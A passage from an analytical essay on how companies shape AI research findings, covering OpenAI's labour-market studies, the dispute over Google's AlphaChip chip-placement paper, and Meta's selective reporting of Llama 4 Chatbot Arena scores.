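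| Tasks outside one's job, July and September 2026 | Do staff use ChatGPT for other people's tasks? Over 800,000 work conversations, then 1.5 million messages. | They do, and some of the tasks become routine. | None |
| Work activities, October 2026 | What work do people bring to ChatGPT? Data on 165 activities in nearly 100 countries. | A dataset for other researchers | None |
| Freelancers, November 2026 | How is AI changing freelance work? A joint study with Upwork. | Demand is shifting, and AI-related projects have larger budgets. | The headline gives no direction for the shift |

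Richmond's report is the strongest evidence against the charge. The 18% and 24% together come to more than 60 million American jobs, and a company that wanted to keep quiet about job losses would hardly have published those figures. OpenAI also released GDPval even though a rival, Anthropic's Claude, scored best. But none of the headline findings is a measured job loss. Richmond writes that the categories "are not job-loss forecasts", and Axios, which saw the report first, covered it under the headline *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026).

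The report's more hopeful category rests on weak data. Whether an occupation shrinks or grows depends partly on how much more of its output customers buy when the price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers, and AI cuts both the price of bookkeeping and the labour needed for a given amount of it by 10%. If customers then buy 15% more, the town needs 115 × 0.9, or about 104 bookkeepers. If they buy only 5% more, it needs about 95.

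OpenAI had its own GPT-5.4 models estimate these responses for each occupation rather than measuring them. Richmond says so plainly and warns that the estimates are no substitute for causal evidence, but also calls them "largely consistent" with published research. That description is generous for teachers, for whom published research gives an elasticity of −0.72 and the models' estimates run from −0.3 to −0.45. In this case, though, the error would make the outlook for teachers too pessimistic.

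The European version has a more positive title, which includes the word "opportunity". Judging by a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席经济学家：欧洲就业问题没有“一刀切”答案* (2026), it also describes jobs as having automation potential, where the American report described a risk. OpenAI filed the European version under "Global Affairs" on its website, as it did the September study of workers.

### Anthropic's answer to the same question

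Anthropic is the company usually contrasted with OpenAI. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), a study of young workers' employment, cites his forecast as an example of public concern. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it.

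Anthropic's economists have been much less alarming than its chief executive, Amodei. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that they "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", as reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Richmond had reached nearly the same view in April, finding it difficult to link AI clearly to the labour market as a whole. This helps OpenAI's case, because Anthropic's economists did not find large losses either, even though doing so would have confirmed Amodei's warnings. The comparison isn't decisive, because both companies sell AI to employers and neither would want to be blamed for layoffs.

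### How the choice of question can tilt research

OpenAI's choice of research questions could skew its published findings. For example, its team might have 20 possible questions about AI and work, half with answers favourable to OpenAI and half with unfavourable ones, but only enough staff to study eight. If the team chose at random, about four of its papers would report unfavourable results. If managers preferred questions about time saved and new skills, perhaps only one would. Every paper could still be correct, and the company would have suppressed nothing, because nobody ran the other twelve studies.

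Two studies of Upwork show how the choice of research question affects the findings. The summary of OpenAI's study emphasises larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA asked what had happened to freelancers in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, and followed 49,610 people through about 2.3 million contracts between 2021 and March 2026. Demand in those categories fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' ratings, education and experience became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. Both studies could be right, since clients may spend more on AI projects while hiring fewer people to write or translate.

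Richmond's report contains a subtler example, a reassuring comparison of unemployment rates that leaves out people who have never had a job, such as some recent graduates. Since early 2024, unemployment had risen by 0.3 percentage points among people in the jobs at higher risk, and by 0.6 points in the jobs that AI was least likely to change soon. Richmond assigned unemployed people to the last occupation they had held, which excluded anyone without one. Much of the damage seems to be among new entrants. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones.

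In its web summary of the report, OpenAI cautions that the unemployment figures do "not prove that AI is having no labor-market effect" and that changes may appear first in hiring and entry-level jobs. Some of the coverage left out this caution. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears* goes well beyond Chatterji's quoted advice to look at "what's actually happening in the data".

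In the September study of about 6,200 employees, tasks from other people's jobs that the employees had tried before grew from 13.1% of their AI work in April to 25.9% in July, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026). Part of that rise may be automatic, because the list of tasks that someone has tried before can only grow. The study also leaves open the obvious question of whether a company still hires as many programmers if its marketing employees write code with ChatGPT.

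This does not prove that managers steered the team away from bad news. OpenAI has unusually good data on how people use ChatGPT but cannot see who has lost a job, so its economists would naturally study use. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs among their topics. Independent researchers also have a narrow focus. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that they have concentrated on employers' demand for workers and neglected many other ways AI could affect the labour market.

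OpenAI also has conflicting interests, because a high score on GDPval alarms professionals but helps sales. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tested AI on whole freelance projects and found that it could complete very few. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference between the two tests' results to the content and context of the tasks, which the tests' designers chose.

### Outside economists and OpenAI's terms

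OpenAI has since brought in economists from universities. Three professors, from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, work part-time in its economist in residence programme, where they lead their own work and advise the team. Three doctoral students are visiting researchers. OpenAI names them all on its page about the programme but does not say who decides whether to publish their findings.

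The terms are clearer for the Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI (2026) launched in June to produce "credible, independent evidence". Its first group has 14 projects. Each receives $25,000, another $7,500 a month for a research assistant and, under a non-disclosure agreement, access to approved data on the use of OpenAI's products. The researchers never see users' conversations. They must do the analysis themselves, and OpenAI (2026) promises them independence in designing and carrying it out.

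OpenAI keeps more control over research questions and publication. It judges proposals partly by how well they fit its own priorities, although these include displaced workers, people who gain nothing from AI, and the market power of large firms. Researchers must share interim findings with the company and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which covers accuracy, privacy, the law and "appropriate context".

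Privacy checks are necessary with data like these, but "appropriate context" is a much vaguer standard. A reviewer who disliked a finding about layoffs could use it to ask for several paragraphs on new jobs. The published terms do not say whether OpenAI can refuse permission or how long it may take. They require only one written output, which may be a memo, so a project could meet them without publishing its results. These terms are preliminary, and the signed contracts may protect researchers better. Professors with permanent posts are also harder to pressure than employees, though they may want OpenAI's data again.

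OpenAI places fewer conditions on the use of the data it released in October. Anyone can download them and compare them with employment figures without showing OpenAI a draft. OpenAI still decides which activities and countries to include, and the data cover how people use ChatGPT but not what happens to their jobs.

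## Google's chip-design paper in Nature

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In a 2021 *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that an AI system could do one difficult part of this work in under six hours, while engineers took months. They added that Google had already used the system for a new TPU. Jeff Dean was the senior author. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

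Google's managers had tried to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" a few months earlier, but they stood by this paper and declined to publish a critique of it by other employees. Since then, critics have mainly argued that AlphaChip looked good because the Google team compared it with poor versions of older methods. Outsiders have found this hard to check because Google kept most of the test data confidential.

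### The task and the method

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Each block in Google's tests contained up to a few hundred macros (large components such as memories) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). Engineers decide where the macros go, and software then fits the cells around them and routes the wires. Long wires slow signals and use more power. Congestion, meaning too many wires in one place, can make a layout unusable. A designer typically tries a layout, waits up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate it, and tries again.

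AlphaChip learns to place macros by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score:

1. Software groups the millions of cells into a few thousand clusters, so that there is less to place.
2. A neural network puts the macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest.
3. A simpler program places the clusters, treating each connection as a spring that pulls its ends together.
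4. The system scores the layout and adjusts the network to make high-scoring layouts more likely.
5. After many thousands of attempts, commercial software places the individual cells around the macros and measures the result.

The score is −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density), where density means how tightly the components are packed. The system estimates the length of each connection as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the parts it joins. For parts at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), that is 3 + 4 = 7. This is much quicker than routing real wires. The score is only a stand-in for the qualities engineers want, and it does not include timing.

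AlphaChip's developers trained it for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks before using it on a new one. They considered this step, called pre-training, its main advantage over older methods, which start afresh on every chip.

### The results and the missing evidence

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks against three baselines. The first was the set of layouts that Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. The second was RePlAce, a placement program from the University of California, San Diego. The third was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. It also accepts some changes that worsen it, less often as the run goes on, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout.

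According to the Google team, RePlAce's layouts for three of the five blocks were unusable. Annealing produced 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip on average, but the team gave only estimates for annealing, not measurements from finished layouts. The abstract calls AlphaChip's layouts "superior or comparable" to the engineers' in "all key metrics", but the results were closer than that implies. AlphaChip's slowest signal was less late than the engineers' on all five blocks, and its wires were shorter on three. But the total lateness of its late signals was greater on three blocks, by 73% on one of them.

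Nobody outside Google could repeat these tests. The company kept the five test blocks, the 20 practice blocks and the settings of its commercial software confidential. The authors offered the code on request, and Google published much of it in January 2022, seven months after the paper. Two components came only as compiled programs that nobody could read, and the code for the annealing baseline was missing. The paper also did not mention that the authors had used starting positions from commercial software before grouping the cells into clusters. By November 2025 Google had still not released all the data and code, according to *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a San Diego study that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues first released in 2023 and reran for a journal in 2025.

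Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who co-wrote the Nature paper, answered in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that every line of the learning method was public, and that a separate Google team had reproduced their results before releasing the code. This would satisfy somebody who wanted to use AlphaChip, but not a reader who doubts the 2021 comparison, which also depends on the chip blocks and the baselines.

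### Weak baselines

A new method's advantage depends on both its own result and the old method's, and the same researchers usually produce both. Suppose a new method needs 100 metres of wire for a block. An old method might need 114 metres if somebody sets it up in an afternoon, and 97 after a month of tuning. The new method then uses either 12% less wire or 3% more, and the published numbers are accurate in either case. Researchers can produce a favourable comparison without intending to. They may have spent years on their own method and have little reason to spend long on its competitor, and a company that plans to use the new method is unlikely to ask them to.

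A second group at Google, which included the machine-learning researcher Satrajit Chatterjee, compared AlphaChip with annealing, an older method, in an unpublished manuscript called *Stronger Baselines*. The group tested both on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits, with the same computing time. It let annealing make two more kinds of change to a layout and start from a better one. Markov (2023), a member of the group, reports in *The False Dawn* that annealing then usually beat AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own score, and in less time. AlphaChip's wires were roughly 20% longer on the public circuits, and on one of those circuits they were 60% longer than RePlAce's.

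Goldie and colleagues reply that a Google committee examined the manuscript in 2022 and found its conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip did much better than the group had reported and also beat the improved annealing. Outsiders can check the results for the IBM circuits but not either side's account of the TPU blocks. On the IBM circuits, the San Diego team found the same ranking with its own version of annealing. Goldie and colleagues consider these circuits, which date from 2004, too old to be informative, though Markov points out that the wire-length estimate works the same way on chips of any age.

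A fair baseline also depends on computing time. Mirhoseini and colleagues counted 1,920 processor-hours per block for AlphaChip and 2,880 for annealing, treating one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, so annealing seemed to have been given more time. But they left out pre-training, which by the same conversion took 20 × 20 × 48 = 19,200 processor-hours. Spread over the five test blocks, this brings AlphaChip to 5,760 hours per block, twice as many as annealing. The two methods would use equal time per block if pre-training were spread over 20 blocks. The omission therefore matters in a comparison of five blocks, though it matters little to a company that places macros on dozens.

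Mirhoseini and colleagues have a better defence of the RePlAce baseline. Markov objects that they ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its designers built it for millions of separate ones. But they had found that clustering improved RePlAce's results, and before publication they had corresponded at length with Andrew Kahng, RePlAce's senior author, about the right settings. Even Markov accepts that AlphaChip outperformed RePlAce on modern chips in the 2023 San Diego study, though by much less than Google had reported.

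### The San Diego study and its rerun

Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng led the San Diego study. Their team worked out what Google's two compiled programs did, wrote its own annealing code, and tested everything on three public processor designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool. According to Markov's summary of the 2023 results, a commercial program from Cadence did best, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip. Cadence's program took between three minutes and two hours per design, while AlphaChip took between 32 and 81 hours.

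Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng and colleagues had not run AlphaChip as the *Nature* paper described. Cheng's team then changed most of what Goldie's team had objected to.

| Objection from AlphaChip's authors | San Diego's answer | What the team changed for the 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The team did no pre-training, so AlphaChip had "never seen a chip before". | Google's own instructions called results without pre-training "comparable or better", and Google had not released a pre-trained model. | It used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and also trained its own. |
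| The team used 20 times fewer experience collectors (programs that try out layouts), 26 instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. | Google engineers had written that more collectors make training faster but not better, and had recommended a setup with 8 graphics processors. | It used 256 collectors and still 8 graphics processors. |
| The team stopped training too early on all four designs for which it published the curves. | Google's guide suggested 200 rounds and did not mention training until the results levelled off. | It trained for 400 rounds and repeated failed runs. |
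| The test chips used old 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes. Google's chips use 7 nanometres or less. | Google had released only one 7-nanometre example. | It added 7-nanometre versions of all three designs and Google's own example. |

The objections were mostly fair. Pre-training is central to AlphaChip, and a test without it cannot show how well the full method works. But Google's instructions had encouraged the team to skip it. The two sides also disagree about whether Google approved the study. Markov writes that Google engineers reviewed it and raised no objections, while Goldie and colleagues say the engineers had warned about its low computing power and old chip technology.

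AlphaChip did not do much better in the rerun. The table shows the results for the 7-nanometre designs, which are the closest to Google's own chips. Each cell gives the wire length after full routing and, except for the engineers, the computing time.

| Design | AlphaChip (best version) | Annealing | RePlAce (2024 version) | Cadence | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 133 macros | 1.01 m, 36 hours | 0.89 m, 11 hours | 0.92 m, 1 minute | 0.84 m, 2 minutes | 1.18 m |
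| BlackParrot, 220 macros | 8.88 m, 58 hours | 7.27 m, 10 hours | 6.72 m, 12 minutes | 6.10 m, 39 minutes | 6.52 m |
| MemPool, 324 macros | 27.21 m, 113 hours | 26.90 m, 10 hours | 26.24 m, 36 minutes | 23.26 m, 65 minutes | 24.57 m |

The team tested each design in three manufacturing processes, nine cases in all, and Cadence's program produced the shortest wires in eight. On AlphaChip's own score, annealing did best in six cases and AlphaChip in the other three, all of them on MemPool, the design with the most cells. Timing was more mixed, and Cheng and colleagues report less total lateness for AlphaChip than for annealing in six of the nine cases. At the Google Cloud prices the team quotes, one AlphaChip run on BlackParrot cost about $2,100 and one annealing run about $36.

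The result on Google's own example is the hardest for AlphaChip's developers to dismiss, because Google chose both the chip and the scoring method. The San Diego team's AlphaChip run scored 0.761, where lower is better. This beat the 0.787 from Google's published run, so the team had probably set the system up properly. Annealing narrowly beat the team's AlphaChip run, with a score of 0.750.

The rerun still has gaps. The team used half as many collectors and graphics processors as Google. Its main comparison left out the newer cell-placement program that Google now recommends, because the team wanted to test the 2021 method. Google had pre-trained its model on TPU blocks, and its researchers advise users to pre-train on their own kind of chip, according to The Decoder. When the San Diego team tried this with MemPool, training often failed to settle on a good layout. But AlphaChip did succeed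 with pre-training on an enlarged version of Google's example with 532 macros, where training from scratch had failed. Google's engineers might therefore get better results on these designs, but they have not published any.

### Starting positions and timing

Critics emphasized the undisclosed starting positions, but the rerun mostly supports Google on this point. In 2023 the San Diego team had found that positions from commercial software shortened AlphaChip's wires by up to 10%, and Markov concluded that the 2021 results had depended on a commercial program. Goldie and colleagues answered that AlphaChip never receives the positions, which are used only to even out the sizes of the clusters. They also objected to the experiment because the San Diego team had placed every component in one corner, which produced useless clusters. When Goldie's team ran the process without starting positions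 for one TPU block, the wires became slightly shorter.

The San Diego team repeated its experiment in 2025 with five different sets of starting positions on one design. This time the commercial positions led to the longest wires, though Cheng and colleagues describe the results as very similar overall. Mirhoseini and colleagues should still have described the step, since nobody could reproduce their method exactly without knowing about it, but it probably does not explain their results.

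The score's weak link to timing is a more serious problem. For 30 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the score and the final measurements, where 1 means that both put the layouts in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. It was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 and 0.09 for the two measures of timing. Goldie and colleagues reply that weak correlations are normal in machine learning, and that the 2023 version of this test excluded most of the study's own layouts. Testing only good layouts does lower the correlation, but engineers choose among good layouts, and for that choice AlphaChip's score is almost no guide to timing. Some of the timing gains reported in 2021 may therefore have come from the commercial software that finished the layouts, or from luck.

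### Commercial software and Google's own chips

Mirhoseini and colleagues did not use commercial placement programs as baselines in their 2021 paper. Goldie and colleagues have since described a blind test that Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts from AlphaChip, human designers and two commercial programs, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and it beat the other on 15 and lost on 1. The remaining comparisons were ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen about one time in 20, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 1 about one time in 2,000.

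The test was well designed, and it contradicts the San Diego results. Google has not published the layouts or named the programs, because the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. The difference in results might come from the chips. TPU blocks seem to be less densely packed than most, which Markov thinks makes commercial programs harder to configure. Chatterjee alleges in court papers that colleagues had warned Google about badly configured programs in its comparisons. Goldie and colleagues object that Cadence's program came out years after AlphaChip and may have borrowed from it. But Cheng and colleagues found that the 2019 version of Cadence's program already produced a layout with 13% less wire than AlphaChip's on the 7-nanometre Ariane.

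The authors' other main argument is that Google uses AlphaChip for its chips. They count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in a later TPU called Trillium and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits the system with better layouts in each generation. The Taiwanese chipmaker MediaTek has announced that it extended AlphaChip for its own chips.

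Markov suggests that Google may be using its own product on blocks where a mediocre layout does no harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and their designers took a long time to trust AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues have the stronger argument, because chip engineers would hardly accept bad layouts for the sake of a research paper. But production use shows only that the layouts were good enough, and perhaps better than what those engineers had before. Google has not said how a well-tuned annealing program would have done on the same blocks, so readers can learn little about the missing baseline from its use of AlphaChip.

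### What a shared public test would settle

Much of this dispute is about measurement, and the two sides could resolve it in a few weeks. They would need to agree on a set of public chips, a computing budget and a final measurement, and then each run its own method. Google could pre-train AlphaChip however it liked, but not on the test chips. This comparison would show whether AlphaChip beats annealing, RePlAce and Cadence's program on those chips, how much pre-training helps, and whether more collectors or longer training would change the result. It would also end the argument about starting positions, because everyone could run AlphaChip with and without them.

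Chip researchers hold such contests regularly. Nineteen teams entered one for macro placement in 2023, and the organisers judged the finalists on 198 unseen designs. According to Markov, the top six used conventional methods without machine learning. Google did not enter. The rules penalised programs that took longer than ten minutes, so the contest would not have been a fair test of AlphaChip. However, the organisers showed that a hidden test on chips from many sources is practical.

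Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego team more than ten times, starting in February 2024, for the files behind its main results and never received them. The team has since published the code, scripts and data for its journal article, though one of its three manufacturing processes is proprietary. Other university researchers have replicated the team's annealing results.

A public test could not show whether the 2021 results were accurate for the five TPU blocks, because only Google has the blocks and the original annealing code. It also could not show what AlphaChip saved Google on real chips or why the company dismissed Chatterjee.

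### Chatterjee's lawsuit and Nature's investigation

Chatterjee raised his concerns inside Google in October 2020, a few weeks before *Nature* received the paper. According to a court ruling that Markov excerpts, he warned that Google "could be charged with fraud" if it kept telling business partners that its method was better than competitors'. *Nature* accepted the paper on 13 April 2021. Two days later, Google gave Chatterjee a written warning for an unprofessional tone and for "making uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct".

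The following February a Google committee turned down *Stronger Baselines*, and Chatterjee again asked the company to correct the published record. Google dismissed him on 23 March 2022. He sued under California's whistleblower law, alleging that the company fired him for threatening to take his suspicions to the chief executive and the board. In August 2023 a judge allowed the case to go ahead. Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement from a Google investigator that Chatterjee suspected fraud but admitted he had no evidence of it. The case is about why Google dismissed him, so a verdict would not show which method places macros better.

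*Nature* could have prevented much of the trouble before publication. Kahng, one of the paper's referees, asked for results on the public IBM circuits, but the journal published the paper without them. He still wrote a favourable commentary for the same issue, urging others to replicate the work. He withdrew the commentary in September 2023, after new information about the methods changed his assessment.

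That same month *Nature* attached a note to the paper, warning readers that its performance claims were in question, and began an investigation that included a second round of peer review. The investigation took about seven months. Goldie and colleagues quote a private letter of April 2024 in which a *Nature* editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum in which the authors described the starting positions and added results for one more TPU block. Google released the pre-trained model at about the same time.

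*Nature*'s reviewers examined the critics' arguments and did not ask for a retraction, which counts in the authors' favour, particularly against the charge of fraud. It is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip is better than annealing, because the authors do not mention any new comparison on public chips as part of the investigation. Markov's peer-reviewed article *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) dismisses the addendum on the grounds that one more secret block proves little and that nobody can tell whether the released model had been trained on a given test chip. Markov also accuses the *Nature* authors of cherry-picking and misreporting. Goldie and colleagues deny both and say he gives no evidence. The weak annealing baseline and the missing data are well documented, but neither shows that anyone meant to deceive.

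### Interests on both sides

Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain from the outcome. Mirhoseini and colleagues declared two patents on their method. They worked for Google, which uses the method in its chips and, according to Chatterjee, was promoting it to a large cloud customer. Dean was the paper's senior author and headed the division that refused to publish the critique. Chatterjee alleges that people who reported to Dean chaired the committee. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive, a company that applies AI to chip design, so they still have a commercial interest in AlphaChip's reputation.

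Among the critics, Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software that competes with AlphaChip. He also co-wrote the internal manuscript that he later cited as independent support for the San Diego findings. Kahng helped create RePlAce and supervised Markov's doctorate. Goldie and colleagues accuse Markov of hiding his job and his part in the manuscript from readers of the 2024 article. He had disclosed both, and his connection to Kahng, in a preprint that April. Chatterjee has a personal interest in the dispute because of his lawsuit.

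Kahng's conduct is hard to explain by self-interest. He welcomed AlphaChip in print when it appeared to have beaten his own program, and the results he published later ranked a competitor's program first. His team's results also require less trust than anyone else's, because other researchers can run most of the tests themselves.

*Nature* has not retracted the paper, which still carries its addendum. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which researchers outside Google had reproduced its results. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published Markov's article, has attached an expression of concern to it and is investigating its content and disclosures. In December 2024, the association's editor-in-chief invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical reply for peer review. Goldie and colleagues point to a follow-up paper from 2021 that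 tested the method on public chips from a 2015 contest. But those chips have only a handful of macros each, as Markov notes, so the test cannot show which method is best for blocks with hundreds.

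## Meta's Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by having visitors write questions and judge the answers. This gives developers less control than Google had in the AlphaChip dispute, where it chose the baselines and kept most of the test chips secret. But developers could still choose which version of a model to enter. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it did not release. The version it did release ranked 30 places lower.

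### How votes become a score

Researchers at Berkeley and several other universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, and an organisation called LMArena grew out of the project. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast afterwards do not count, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the resulting scores.

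A simple percentage of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that sports statisticians also use. It gives each competitor a positive strength, θ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B)

LMArena's software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and converts each strength into a score:

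score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A should beat B in two votes out of three, and B should beat C equally often. The formula also predicts that A would beat C in four votes out of five, even if no one has ever compared the two. Each doubling of strength adds about 120 points. The best models are usually much closer together than this, and a lead of 20 points means winning only about 53% of the votes.

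LMArena also calculates a margin of error for each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores are higher by more than the margins of error, so models with similar scores can share a rank.

### The version Meta ranked and the version it released

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (LMArena's scores resemble Elo ratings in chess.) That score put Maverick in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

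Meta had disclosed that the ranked version was experimental, but had not explained that it behaved differently from the one anybody could download. On the Arena, the model appeared as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but nothing on the Arena warned readers that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

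Users soon noticed that the downloaded Maverick answered differently from the experimental version on LMArena. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the questions, answers and votes. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With LMArena's style control setting, which adjusts the scores for length and formatting, it fell from second place to fifth.

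LMArena then entered the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. This was well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AiNews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*. Style control had explained only three of the 30 places between the two versions. Perhaps it does not correct for a friendly tone, or perhaps the versions differed in more than style.

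The table compares the Arena results with other early tests of Llama 4.

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena at launch | Experimental Maverick | 1417 points, 2nd place |
| Chatbot Arena with style control | Experimental Maverick | 5th place |
| Chatbot Arena, 12 April | Released Maverick | 32nd place |
| Artificial Analysis, an index of seven standard tests | Released Maverick and Scout | 49 and 36 at first, 50 and 43 after a change in marking |
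| Fiction.live, questions about stories of 120,000 tokens (word fragments) | Released Maverick and Scout | 28.1% and 15.6% correct, against 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The released version of Maverick did respectably on standard tests but poorly on long texts. Its 32nd place on the Arena makes it look worse than it was, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder pointed out that Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, ranked above two widely used Claude models from Anthropic. However, Meta had advertised its own place in the ranking, which made it hard for the company to dismiss the ranking as uninformative.

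### Meta's denial and LeCun's account

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena put most of the blame on Meta and promised to update its own rules. It said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, went further in Interconnects' *Llama 4* and called the results "fake". That is too strong, since real visitors had voted for the model Meta submitted, but the result was misleading because Meta used it to promote a different model.

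Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions, that the one with the advertised score was optimised for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open model. Meta did not explain why it had not released that version, and heise online called the answer evasive.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote. He said users were seeing uneven quality because services had not yet set the models up properly. Some evidence supports this kind of explanation. Scout gained seven points on Artificial Analysis' index when the firm began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", so the first tests had understated its ability. But a faulty set-up cannot explain the difference between two separate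 versions on the Arena.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". The team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to the extracts in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

Reporting scores from several versions of a model can produce a set of results that no single version could achieve. Suppose a team has three versions and three tests. The first version scores 80, 70 and 60, the second 60, 80 and 70, and the third 70, 60 and 80, so each averages 70. If the team reports the best score on each test, it can publish 80 for all three. Every score would be accurate, but a customer would get a model that averages 70.

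LeCun's account fits what LMArena had already found, and it does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can switch between variants without training any of them on test questions. But LeCun worked in Meta's research lab rather than in the group that built Llama 4, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. He was also leaving to start his own company and openly criticised Meta's new AI leadership, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes. For benchmarks other than the Arena, his claim is plausible, but the main evidence for it is his own statement.

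He also said that, as a result, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and "basically sidelined the entire Gen AI organization", according to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*. If so, exaggerating the results hurt the group more than a modest ranking would have, but only because outsiders could download the model and compare it with the reported results.

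### Twenty-seven private variants

LMArena let developers test unreleased models on the Arena under code names, and it published no scores for those they decided not to release. At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how heavily some companies had used this arrangement. The paper used records of two million votes and data on 243 public models from 42 developers.

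LMArena had removed the private tests from the data it shared, so the researchers looked for them on the site itself. Between January and March 2025, they used a program to hold 5,864 conversations there and ask each anonymous model who it was. LMArena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these conversations should not have affected the rankings. Twenty-seven of the unreleased models on the main leaderboard identified themselves as Meta's. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7, while the researchers found none from university labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

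A model's own answer is imperfect evidence of who made it. Several of LMArena's experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT because they passed questions on to other companies' models. Anyone can also modify an open Llama model, and the result may still call itself Llama. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta had similar code names, from "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", and the researchers recorded only 18 identifying answers from all seven. If someone else made those seven, Meta would still have tested 20. The researchers may also have missed some Meta models, since they had only a small sample of conversations. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but refers to one developer that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that ranked second.

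Developers normally try many variants while building a model, and they usually finish with several candidates that are good at different things. Asking thousands of people which they prefer is a sensible way to choose among them. Publishing the winner's score without mentioning the other 26 variants is selective reporting.

### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1400. The votes are a sample, so each measured score will be too high or too low. If the standard error, the typical size of this random error, is 10 points, a single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or nearly half.

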